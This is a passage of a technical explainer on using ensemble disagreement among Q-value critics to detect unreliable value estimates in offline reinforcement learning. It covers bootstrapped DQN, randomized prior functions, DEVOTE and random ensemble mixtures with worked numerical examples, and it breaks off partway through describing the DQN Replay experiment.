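# Ensemble disagreement as a detector of unreliable value estimates

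## Why value estimates fail away from the data, and what several networks add

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act, relies heavily on learned estimates of future reward. These estimates can be badly wrong in situations that the training data do not cover. A simple check is to train several neural networks separately and compare their predictions for the same input. The spread among those predictions is called ensemble disagreement. If the estimates differ widely, most of them must be wrong. It is much less clear whether agreement means they are accurate.

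### From rewards to critics

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step the agent observes a state (such as the joint angles of a robot) and takes an action (such as applying a torque to a motor). The environment returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that selects an action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. A good policy collects as much of this discounted reward as possible over time.

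The Q-value, or action value, of an action in a state is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. An agent that knew the Q-values could act well by picking the action with the largest one. Most problems have far too many states to list, so a neural network called the critic predicts the Q-values.

Training a critic requires labels, and the true long-run total is rarely available. The standard substitute is the Bellman target:

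$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the observed reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the policy selects there, and Q(s′, a′) the critic's prediction for that action. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state where the critic predicts 6 for the policy's next action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If the critic predicted 5 for the step just taken, training moves that prediction toward 6.4. In Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest prediction. Actor-critic methods use a second network, the actor, to produce a′, and training pushes the actor toward actions with high predicted values.

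The word "bootstrap" has two meanings in this literature. In temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that use Bellman targets, bootstrapping means training one prediction on another, as the 6.4 above depends on the 6. In statistics, it means resampling. From a dataset of five records, one draws five times with replacement, gets perhaps records 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4, fits a model to those, and repeats this for the next model. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses the word in both senses. Many "bootstrap ensembles" skip the resampling, and their members differ only in their random starting weights, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out in a footnote.

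### How one bad prediction spreads

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment. It suits problems where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. For example, a hospital has years of treatment records but cannot let a half-trained policy treat patients. Such a dataset never covers every state-action pair. The pairs it does not cover are out of distribution (OOD), and the error in a critic's predictions for them is called extrapolation error.

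*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) and *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) explained how this error causes damage. Current work such as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still credits both with this explanation.

A warehouse robot is at a junction with three exits, each of which ends the run. The log of past runs contains many examples of turning left and going straight, but none of turning right.

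| Exit | In the log? | True value | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Straight | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Right | no | 2 | 20 |

Training fits the critic only to recorded actions, so the first two predictions are accurate. The data contains no label for the right turn, so the prediction of 20 there is a by-product of fitting the weights to the recorded actions.

The policy then favours the right turn because it has the highest prediction. The error also spreads to earlier states, because their targets depend on the predicted values at the junction. The junction follows a corridor, where the log contains two actions. Turning back ends the run with a reward of 10. Driving forward earns 1 and leads to the junction, so its value under the best play is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and the robot ought to turn back. However, the Bellman target for driving forward uses the inflated prediction,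 which gives 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. After training on that target, the policy drives forward, turns right and collects 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 instead of 10. One step earlier, the target for entering the corridor becomes 0.9 × 19 = 17.1, but the correct value is 9.

The data cover driving forward well, and the critic matches that action's label of 19 exactly, so the training loss there is zero. Someone who monitored only this fit would not notice a problem.

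Kumar and colleagues put the spread into an inequality. Write ζ for the gap between the critic's prediction and the true optimal Q-value, and δ for the error that the critic makes in fitting its current target. At training round k,

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Each round of training carries over the previous error at the next state, multiplied by the discount factor γ, and adds new fitting error. If no round adds more than δ at any state-action pair, the bound on the total error converges to δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ when γ = 0.9 and 100δ when γ = 0.99. For out-of-distribution (OOD) pairs, δ itself is likely to be large, because training never directly reduces the fitting error there.

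With neural networks, the outcome can be worse than a fixed multiple. A network does not store each prediction separately, so raising the value of "forward in the corridor" may also raise the value of "right at the junction", which raises the next target for "forward". In the example, the predictions grow without limit if each extra point on "forward" adds more than about 1.11 points (1/0.9) to "right". *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) derives a general condition of this type for very wide networks, in which training is liable to diverge once the discount factor times a measure of the similarity between the recorded pairs and the pairs used in the targets reaches 1.

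Extrapolation errors can cause a consistent upward bias even if the critic underestimates as many unrecorded actions as it overestimates. The policy picks the actions with the highest estimated values, so it favors the ones the critic overestimates.

During training, the problem is unfamiliar actions. Levine and colleagues observe that every state used in a Bellman target comes from the dataset, and only the action paired with it may be new. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the trained policy is run and departs from the recorded trajectories.

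### Why an offline learner cannot correct it

An agent that still interacts with its environment corrects such errors as it collects new data. If the critic predicts 20 for turning right, the robot makes the turn and receives 2, and training on the new record lowers the prediction. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help in this setting, since it leads the agent to places it has not yet tried. Offline, the robot never makes the turn, so no new record corrects the prediction.

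Their experiments isolate the effect of this missing feedback rather well. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm. In one test, an offline learner trained alongside an ordinary agent, using the same algorithm and exactly the transitions that agent was collecting. The offline learner did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the ordinary agent's stayed stable. A second test used a large, deliberately varied dataset from a full training run of a million steps, and the estimates were still highly unstable. In a third, the learner trained on a million transitions from an expert, but it soon began choosing actions the expert never took, and failed.

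Adding more data of the same kind does not fix the problem. Kumar and colleagues trained another actor-critic method, SAC (soft actor-critic), on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The actual returns were negative while the critic predicted very large positive ones, and adding samples did not close the gap. This fits the account above, since ten times as many left turns still provide no information about turning right. The data's coverage of actions matters more than its quantity. Levine and colleagues report that standard actor-critic methods can do very well offline when the data come from uniformly random actions, so that no action is out of distribution.

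### What several critics add

One remedy, which both founding papers propose in some form, is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. But this also excludes unrecorded actions whose values the critic predicts correctly. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) argue in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* that it is better to restrain the agent only where the predictions are uncertain. This requires a suitable measure of uncertainty.

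Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the outcomes, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". A person may be equally unsure whether the coin will land heads or tails and whether the word means head or tail, but study can settle only the meaning of the word, which is in a dictionary.

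At the junction the two can come apart completely. Suppose that going straight pays 16 half the time and nothing otherwise. The outcome of any single run is a gamble, yet with thousands of records the average of 8 is known very precisely: high aleatoric uncertainty, hardly any epistemic. The right turn always pays exactly 2, and since nobody has tried it the uncertainty about its value is entirely epistemic. A Q-value is itself an average over outcomes, so a warning about unreliable Q-values should respond to the right turn and ignore the gamble. (With only a handful of records the gamble would matter too, since a few lucky runs could distort the average.)

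An ensemble tries to measure epistemic uncertainty by training N critics, its members, on the same problem. Their average prediction is the ensemble mean, written Q̄. Their disagreement about a state-action pair is the standard deviation of their predictions, or its square, the variance:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Q_i(s,a)-\bar{Q}(s,a)\right)^2}$$

Four critics for the warehouse robot might give these figures:

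| Exit | Predictions | Ensemble mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 8.1, 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.07 |
| Right | 20, 14, 12, 6 | 13.0 | 5.0 |

Averaging alone helps a little and leaves the robot turning right, since 13 still beats 8. The useful information is in the last column.

All the methods in this field rely on the hypothesis that ensemble members agree on state-action pairs covered by the data and disagree elsewhere. An and colleagues explain that members agree on the recorded pairs because training explicitly pulls each one toward its targets there. Training applies no such pull elsewhere, which leaves members free to disagree but doesn't guarantee that they will. If all four critics had predicted 20 for the right turn, the disagreement would be zero and their shared error would go unnoticed.

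An experiment designed for a different purpose provides some evidence for the hypothesis. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) paired an active network, which played Atari games, with a passive network of identical design that learned from the same stream of data. The two tended to give similar values to the actions that the active network preferred, but their values for the other actions were less correlated. Across 57 games, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Two networks with the same data can therefore disagree about the less familiar actions. The comparison, which the paper describes as informal, does not establish that the size of the disagreement matches the size of the error.

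*UNIQ* (2026), which proposes an offline method that adjusts its own degree of caution, describes ensemble variance as a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in regions unseen during training. The evidence it cites comes from supervised learning, where the labels are fixed in advance. How much of that evidence applies to a critic, whose labels contain predictions, is an open question. *UNIQ* also acknowledges that the scale of the disagreement depends on the task, so a disagreement of 5 may be large in one task and small in another.

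### Exploring, penalizing, warning

Researchers put disagreement to three uses, and these place quite different demands on it.

Exploration methods treat disagreement as a reason to try an action. A common method adds the standard deviation to the ensemble mean, which gives the right turn a score of 18, so the robot tries it. Osband and colleagues instead pick one member at random at the start of each episode and follow it until the episode ends. Three of the four critics above rate the right turn over going straight, so the robot would turn right in about three out of four episodes until the new records lowered the predictions. If the disagreement is misleading, the robot wastes some episodes.

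Penalization during training works the other way round and is the main use of disagreement offline. It replaces the plain prediction with a lower confidence bound (LCB), the ensemble mean minus a multiple of the disagreement. With a multiple of 1, the right turn scores 13 − 5 = 8.0 and going straight scores 7.93, so the robot still makes the wrong choice. With a multiple of 2, the scores are 3.0 and 7.86, and it goes straight. The size of the multiple therefore matters a good deal, as does where the penalty is applied. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that penalizing the targets of recorded actions was not enough, and added a separate penalty on sampled OOD actions. An and colleagues' SAC-N takes the minimum over the critics, which has a similar effect.

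Levine and colleagues argue that disagreement must be much more reliable for this cautious use than for exploration. An exploring agent only needs good behaviour to be among the possibilities it tries, however much bad behaviour is there too. An offline learner needs the disagreement to reflect how trustworthy each Q-value is. If the disagreement is too large, the penalty rules out good actions and learning stalls, but if it is too small for even a few overrated actions, the policy will move toward them.

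A run-time warning uses ensemble disagreement only after the agent is deployed, and does not change the value estimates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020), a simulated car switches to a safe fallback action whenever the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Uncertainty rose in situations outside the training distribution, and sometimes in rare situations within it that the agent had met too seldom to learn properly. This method needs a threshold that separates dangerous predictions from sound ones, and a fallback that is safe in the state where the warning is triggered.

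## Where disagreement comes from: bootstrapped DQN and random prior functions

An ensemble can flag the untried right turn only if something makes its members predict different values for it. Osband and colleagues introduced bootstrapped DQN in 2016. In its main experiments, the members' predictions differed even though every member learned from the same data. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network as the critic. Researchers commonly test it on Atari video games, where its input is the screen image.

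### Ten heads on one network

A DQN agent stores its recent experience in a replay buffer and trains on small random samples from it, called minibatches. It mostly takes the action with the highest predicted value and occasionally a random one, a rule known as ε-greedy. Bootstrapped DQN trains the same way but uses an ensemble to explore.

Ten separate networks would need roughly ten times the computation, so the Atari version passes the image through a single set of layers, the trunk, which branches into K = 10 heads. Each head is one ensemble member, with its own hidden layer of 512 units and its own output for every action. This network took less than 20% longer to run than plain DQN. However, the heads are less diverse because they all depend on the trunk's features, and ensembles with a shared trunk failed on hard offline tasks.

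Each head also has its own Bellman target. DQN computes its targets with a target network, a copy of the critic that stays fixed for a while (here 10,000 steps) so that the labels do not shift with every update. In bootstrapped DQN, head k learns only from the fixed copy of head k, written Q⁻ₖ:

$$y_k = r + \gamma\, Q^-_k\big(s', \arg\max_{a} Q_k(s',a)\big)$$

The current head picks the next action and the fixed copy evaluates it. This refinement, double DQN, reduces overestimation.

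A random mask determines which heads learn from which record. For each record the agent draws K zeros and ones, each of them a 1 with probability p, and head k trains on the record only if its entry mₖ is 1. The update to the weights is proportional to

$$m_k\,\big(y_k - Q_k(s,a)\big)\,\nabla Q_k(s,a)$$

Each head trains on each transition with probability p. Setting p = 0.5 gives each head a different random half of the experience, which approximates the statistical bootstrap with little computation, while p = 1 trains every head on all of it.

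The trunk receives updates from all ten heads at once, which effectively raises its learning rate. In some games, this caused learning to settle too early on a mediocre policy. Osband and colleagues therefore scaled each head's gradient by 1/K, which gave the best final scores but slowed early learning.

The agent picks one head at random for each episode and follows it throughout, without computing a standard deviation across the heads. Disagreement affects the agent's behavior only when the chosen head overrates an untried action, so it leads the agent to try unfamiliar actions rather than avoid them.

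### Why the agent keeps to one head

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the need for this commitment with a diver on an N × N grid. Each episode starts in the top left corner. The diver sinks one row per step and moves left or right. Each step right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N, and the bottom right corner holds a chest with either a treasure (reward 1) or a bomb (reward −1). The diver can find out which it is only by moving right N times in a row.

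Random actions reach the chest with probability 1/2ᴺ, so with N = 50 the diver needs about 1.1 quadrillion episodes on average. A bonus for immediately informative actions also fails, because once the diver knows which button means "right" in the first cell, it incurs a penalty for pressing that button again and learns nothing new at that step.

A randomized value function solves the problem. Before each episode, the agent draws one Q-function that is plausible given the data so far, and acts on it until the episode ends. Until the diver has seen the chest, it holds treasure in half of these draws, and a diver acting on one of them moves right wherever the correct button is known. The expected learning time is at most 2N episodes, or 100 for N = 50. In bootstrapped DQN, the agent draws from K heads, each of which is a plausible Q-function.

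The 2016 experiments tested this on a chain of N states. Each episode lasted N + 9 steps, and the best policy always moved right and earned 10. An agent passed once it had earned 10 in a hundred episodes. Any strategy without multi-step exploration needs at least 99 + 2ᴺ⁻¹¹ episodes on average, which exceeds the experiment's limit of 2,000 from N = 22 onwards. Only bootstrapped DQN, whose heads had no shared trunk in this test, passed on long chains. One variant used the same architecture but drew a new head at every step, and another followed the majority vote of the heads. Both failed, so a varied ensemble was not enough without following one head throughout an episode.

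The gains on Atari were more modest. Across 49 games, with 200 million frames each, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average. Peak scores hardly changed. Bootstrapped DQN had the higher peak in 24 games, double DQN had it in 24, and they tied in one. The paper also reports a normalized measure of the reward collected during the first 20 million frames, averaged over 14 games. DQN scored 0.35 on this measure, while bootstrapped DQN scored 0.62 without 1/K scaling and 0.41 with the scaling, which its peak scores depended on.

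In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN found no reward in 200 million. But the bootstrapped agent did not learn properly from this success, and its best score was 100, against a human score of 4,753.

Osband and colleagues also suggested using the heads' votes as a warning where a poorly understood action could be dangerous. In their videos, the heads agreed at crucial moments and differed at less important ones. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) built on this idea with an agent that asks an expert for help when the heads' divergence is high compared with recent steps. On four tasks, it learned faster than methods that received the same amount of demonstration passively. Even when the vote is unanimous, the heads may predict the action's value incorrectly,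 because the vote shows only which action each head ranks first.

### What makes the heads differ

The Atari runs used p = 1, so bootstrapped DQN was itself a "bootstrap ensemble" without resampling, and the masks contributed nothing to those results. In trial runs, smaller values of p performed about as well but needed more training passes. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) later tried p = 0.75, and performance fell in the environments tested. Masks leave each head with fewer records and effectively smaller minibatches, which may explain the drop, but the paper could not establish the cause. These results concern game scores, and the masks may still have changed how much the heads disagreed.

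Masks probably matter little on Atari. The games are deterministic, so the recorded data contain no random variation for resampling to reveal. DQN also changes its policy so slowly that even with p = 0.5 the heads would probably train on nearly identical experience. By contrast, Osband and colleagues (2016) found that resampling was essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates in a regression task with noisy data.

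According to *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017), heads trained on the same samples differ only in their initialization, but this leaves out what happens during training. Random starting weights do supply the original differences, and deep networks that start with different weights can extrapolate differently even after they fit the same data.

Networks that each draw their own minibatches can come to differ because they see the data in different orders. The heads of a shared network process the same minibatches in the same order, so order cannot make them differ, although random minibatches may enlarge a difference that already exists.

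Separate targets cannot create a difference either. Two heads with identical weights and data would compute identical targets and never diverge. However, separate targets carry a disagreement back to earlier states. Consider the warehouse robot and its four critics, whose predictions for the right turn were 20, 14, 12 and 6. The target for driving forward in the corridor is 1 + 0.9 × the best value at the junction:

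| Critic | Best value at the junction | Its own target for driving forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (right) | 19.0 |
| 2 | 14 (right) | 13.6 |
| 3 | 12 (right) | 11.8 |
| 4 | 8 (straight) | 8.2 |

After training on these targets, the critics disagree about driving forward by 3.9, even though the log covers that action well. They should disagree, because the value of driving forward depends on an exit whose value is unknown. If all four critics had trained on one target computed from their mean prediction, each would have learned 1 + 0.9 × 13 = 12.7, and the disagreement would have disappeared.

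Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove this in a simple case. If a random prediction is fitted by squared error to an independent random target, the best fit has no spread, however uncertain the target is. Uncertainty about a later state's value carries over to an earlier state's only if the two estimates vary together, as they do when each head learns from its own target.

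### A doubt that resampling cannot create

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer also raised a more basic objection. Resampling only reuses the observed data, so it cannot produce uncertainty beyond what comes from variation in those data. If an agent has only observed rewards of zero, every resample consists of zeros, and all members may learn to predict zero everywhere.

One demonstration used eleven evenly spaced points on a line, ten with the value 0 and the rightmost with the value 5. An ensemble of small networks that differed only in their starting weights fitted all the points and showed almost no disagreement anywhere, even far outside the data. A bootstrapped ensemble disagreed widely to the right, which makes sense because a resample of eleven points leaves out the rightmost one about 35% of the time. It still showed almost no disagreement to the left, where all the values were 0.

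Their remedy is to give each member a fixed random function:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

Here fₖ is the trainable network, pₖ is a network with fixed random weights, and β sets the scale of pₖ. The network pₖ is called the prior function because it represents a belief held before seeing any data. Training adjusts fₖ so that the sum matches the labels, and the sum also appears in the Bellman targets. On recorded pairs, fₖ learns to cancel the prior. Training doesn't force it to do so on other pairs, so part of the prior remains there and the members disagree.

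Suppose that the robot's log contains only left turns and straight runs, all with a reward of 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each fₖ extrapolates to the right turn by averaging its outputs for the other two exits. Without a prior, every fₖ outputs 0 for both recorded exits, and hence 0 for the right turn. The disagreement is zero, whichever records each member trained on. With a prior and β = 2, three members might look like this:

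| Member | βp: left, straight, right | f after training: left, straight | f extrapolated: right | Prediction: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −0.4, 1.4 | −0.8, 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.6, 1.0, −1.2 | 0.6, −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | −0.2, −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

All three members still predict exactly 0 for the recorded exits, but their disagreement about the right turn is now 1.1. The predictions are no better informed than before, but members 1 and 3 rate the right turn above 0, so an agent that follows one member per episode would turn right about two times in three.

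The example shows two limits of disagreement as a measure of error. Doubling β would double the disagreement to 2.2 with no change in the data, so its size depends partly on the designer's choice of β. The prior also helps only if fₖ does not cancel it by accident. If member 1's scaled prior for the right turn had been 0.2, the average of its scaled priors for the other exits, its prediction for the right turn would again have been 0.

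### The case where the spread is exactly right

In one setting, this procedure reproduces exact Bayesian inference. Suppose that labels are linear in known features, yᵢ = xᵢᵀθ plus independent Gaussian noise of known variance v. Before any data, each component of θ has an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance λ. To build member k, add fresh noise of variance v to every label, which gives ỹᵢ, draw a random θ̃ₖ from the prior, and solve

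$$\theta_k = \tilde\theta_k + \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top(\tilde\theta_k+\theta)\big)^2 + \frac{v}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term corresponds to the fixed prior function and the second to the trained network. The result is an exact random draw from the posterior, the distribution of θ that Bayes' rule gives from the prior and the data.

The proof for the spread is short. Let X be the matrix with the feature vectors as rows. The posterior covariance is

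$$A = \left(\tfrac{1}{v}X^\top X + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}$$

The label noise contributes A(XᵀX/v)A to the members' covariance, and the prior draws contribute A(I/λ)A. Their sum is A A⁻¹ A = A, as required.

With a single feature equal to 1, one observed label of 0, v = 1 and λ = 4, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Label noise contributes 0.64 of this and the prior 0.16, so leaving out either would understate the uncertainty. After a hundred labels of 0, the variance falls to about 0.01, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should with more data.

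A critic does not meet these conditions because it is nonlinear, its labels contain its own predictions, and the noise variance is unknown. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer present the result as a sanity check. The 2017 work on randomized value functions proves that the total reward lost while learning grows slowly with the number of episodes. But that proof covers only agents that store a separate value for every state-action pair, and its guarantee is an average over environments drawn from an assumed prior distribution.

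For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. The 2018 paper compared three ensembles of 20 networks on a grid like the diver's, where the treasure was certain and N ranged from 5 to 60. This time the ensembles did resample, giving each member each record with a probability of 50%. One ensemble had no prior, another had a penalty that pulled the weights toward their starting values, and the third had fixed prior functions. All three beat ε-greedy, but random starting weights and resampling were not enough to solve the large grids. Only the ensemble with prior functions solved them, with a learning time that grew roughly as N³.

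In a second task, the agent had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. Moving the cart incurred a penalty, and the agent earned a reward only when the pole was upright. Again, only the ensemble with prior functions earned a positive reward. With a small β, the agent learned only to stand still, and with a large β, it took longer to overcome the influence of the prior.

### Which prior?

The experiments of 2018 used ordinary random networks as priors. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, examined this choice and proposed an exploration algorithm called DEVOTE. They compared a bootstrapped ensemble of ten networks without priors, an ensemble whose priors were random ReLU networks (the usual kind, made of piecewise linear units), and one whose priors were sums of random cosine waves:

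$$p_k(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i^\top x + b_i)$$

The frequencies ωᵢ and shifts bᵢ are random. A length scale ℓ controls how quickly the function varies. With a shorter ℓ, the function's value at one point is less useful for predicting its value at another.

In an artificial one-dimensional task, the training data formed separate clusters. Both the bootstrapped ensemble and the ensemble with ReLU priors became confident in the gaps between clusters, where their predictions were inaccurate. Samples of the ReLU priors were almost straight lines over this range. A network that cancels a straight line at the clusters also tends to cancel it between them, much as in the case where member 1's prior happened to be an average. The cosine priors kept varying in the gaps, so disagreement remained there.

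The team then held out the middle third of the data, along one input dimension, in each of eight standard regression datasets. They evaluated the uncertainty estimates with two measures. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a badly predicted point from the gap has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar point, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second is the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error over all test points.

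| Ensemble | Detection of badly predicted gap points (AUROC) | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, no prior | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| ReLU prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine prior, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The cosine prior was clearly the best at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. But the plain bootstrapped ensemble was better at indicating how wrong a prediction was, and even its correlation was weak. On one dataset, about power output, all three correlations were practically zero. (The "true" values here came from a reference network trained on the full data, so the errors are approximate.)

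The split may come from what the networks were trained on. The bootstrapped members trained on the labels. In the ensembles with priors, a separate network learned the labels, and the uncertainty came from networks trained only to cancel their priors at the training inputs. That uncertainty reflects where the data lie but contains no information about how hard the labels are to predict, so a prior function mainly measures how familiar an input is.

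Value learning brought a further failure. When the sum fₖ + βpₖ appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, the trainable network in effect learns from an altered reward:

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\beta\, p_k(s',a') - \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

If the scaled prior is 1 at the current pair and −2 at the next, and the discount factor is 0.9, a true reward of 0 becomes 0.9 × (−2) − 1 = −2.8. A perfect fit would cancel the prior terms, but in practice they act as noise that spreads through the targets.

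DEVOTE therefore divides the work among three networks. One learns the values from the rewards alone, another cancels the prior on recorded pairs, and a third carries what remains of the prior back to earlier states. In tests with a fixed policy on the pole task, this separation improved both the detection of unfamiliar states and the correlation with the actual value error. On a simulated running robot, it did so only for length scales of 2.5 or more. In rarely visited regions, value predictions were poor with either method. The separation gave better warning of the extrapolation error there but did not reduce it much.

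The last failure arises because the states an agent is uncertain about change as it explores, and the networks can gradually lose the ability to adapt. In a U-shaped maze, an agent explored one arm and then stalled. Periodically moving part of the network weights toward fresh random values restored its progress.

With these changes, DEVOTE explored more of a spiral maze and of the running robot's range of speeds than four competing methods, and it matched the best of them on a 50 × 50 version of the diver's grid. One competitor, an ensemble with ReLU priors that followed one member per episode, was essentially the 2018 method. It did well in the maze but helped little elsewhere. DEVOTE's bonus adds up the average size of the leftover prior and no longer relies on the spread between members. This change gave a stronger exploration signal.

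The best length scale also varied by environment, from 1 in the maze to 7.5 for the running robot, and the team chose it through trial runs of exploration. An offline learner cannot make such runs, so it would need another way to choose its prior, and therefore the size of its uncertainty estimates.

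## Random ensemble mixtures: averaging the members without a penalty

Random ensemble mixture (REM) pulls the members of an ensemble together, whereas prior functions keep them apart. It trains many heads so that any weighted average of them is a valid Q-function, and acts on their plain average. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2020) introduced REM and reported strong offline results on Atari.

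### One update with three heads

REM uses a DQN whose last layer branches into K heads, 200 of them in the offline Atari experiments. The heads share every earlier layer, so they have less of their own than the heads of bootstrapped DQN, each of which had a separate hidden layer. For each minibatch, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every head and divides the draws by their sum. This gives non-negative weights α₁, …, α_K that add up to one. REM then requires the weighted mixture of the heads to satisfy the Bellman equation, which means that the mixed prediction must match a target computed from the same mixture:

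$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')}\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\ell\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k Q_k(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'}\sum_k \alpha_k Q^-_k(s',a')\Big)\right]$$

As before, Q⁻ₖ is the fixed copy of head k. The function ℓ is the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for small errors and linear for large ones, so that a single large error cannot dominate an update. In the example below, the loss becomes linear at an error of 1.

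Suppose the warehouse robot has three heads, and the minibatch contains the record of driving forward in the corridor, with its reward of 1.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | |
| Weight α | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
| Junction, right (fixed copy) | 20 | 12 | 6 | 12.5 |
| Junction, straight (fixed copy) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Corridor, forward | 6 | 8 | 14 | 9 |

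The best mixed value at the junction is 12.5, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 12.5 = 12.25. The mixed prediction is 9, which is 3.25 too low. Each head moves up in proportion to its weight. If the update acted directly on the predictions with a step size of 1, they would become 6.25, 8.5 and 14.25. Head 3 goes up even though its prediction was already above the target, because the update corrects only the mixture's error.

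The next time this record comes up, the weights might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The mixed value of turning right is 8.6, the target is 8.74, and the mixed prediction is 12.3. The prediction is above the target, so this time all three heads move down, head 3 the most. Each head gets its own correction only over many such draws.

REM neither measures nor penalizes disagreement. Its loss has no variance term, and the agent picks the action with the highest equally weighted average of the heads' value estimates. The robot turns right whether the three heads predict 20, 12 and 6 for the right turn or all predict 12.67, because the average is the same.

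Disagreement adds a little noise to the targets. With weights drawn this way, a mixture typically differs from the plain average by about the disagreement divided by √(3K). For 200 heads and a disagreement of 5, the difference is about 0.2, upward about as often as downward. A lower confidence bound with a multiple of 2 would instead subtract 10 from the average.

*DR3* (2021) nevertheless calls REM an "uncertainty-based" algorithm, and *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it under uncertainty estimation. The survey also says that Agarwal and colleagues trained a simpler ensemble on disjoint parts of the dataset, but they describe training its members on identical minibatches in the same order, with only the starting weights differing.

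### What the mixing does instead

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all heads are identical once the loss reaches its global minimum. At that minimum, every mixture of heads fits as well as the best single Q-function. If two heads differed, their infinitely many mixtures would all minimize the ordinary DQN loss. The proof assumes that only finitely many Q-functions do, so the heads cannot differ.

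This assumption fails for the warehouse log. The log has no right turn, so a critic can give that exit a value of 2, 5 or 7.3 and still fit every record perfectly, since going straight remains the best exit at 8. Infinitely many Q-functions therefore minimize the loss, and the theorem does not imply that the heads will agree about the right turn, let alone agree on its true value.

The team hypothesized that REM scores well because its random weights make value learning more robust, much as dropout does. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training so that the network cannot depend too much on any one of them. Consistent with this hypothesis, REM learned faster and reached higher final scores on six games when its members were separate networks, whose estimates vary more.

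Averaging has a simpler benefit as well. *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) points out that if an out-of-distribution action distorts one network more than the others, the average will probably soften the error. How much it helps depends on what the members have in common. Write each prediction as the true value Q plus an error c that all heads share and an error eₖ specific to head k. Because the weights add up to one,

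$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,(Q + c + e_k) = Q + c + \sum_k \alpha_k e_k$$

If the eₖ are independent, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 5, averaging 200 heads equally reduces the standard deviation of their contribution to 5/√200, or about 0.35. A shared error of 10 stays at 10, regardless of the weights or the number of heads. If the heads overrate the right turn for the same reason, such as a misleading feature in the layers they share, the mixture overrates it just as much.

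### The DQN Replay experiment

To test offline learning at scale, Agarwal and colleagues trained ordinary DQN agents online on 60 Atari games, with five agents per game and 200 million frames per agent, and recorded all their experience. This version of the games repeats the previous action with 25% probability, whatever the agent chooses, so outcomes are random. Each agent acts only on every fourth frame, which leaves about 50 million records per agent. The resulting DQN Replay Dataset contains 300 logs with about 15 billion records in total.

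Each offline agent learned from one log. The team scored it on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the fully trained online DQN gets 100%, and compared REM with five baselines:

- the original DQN
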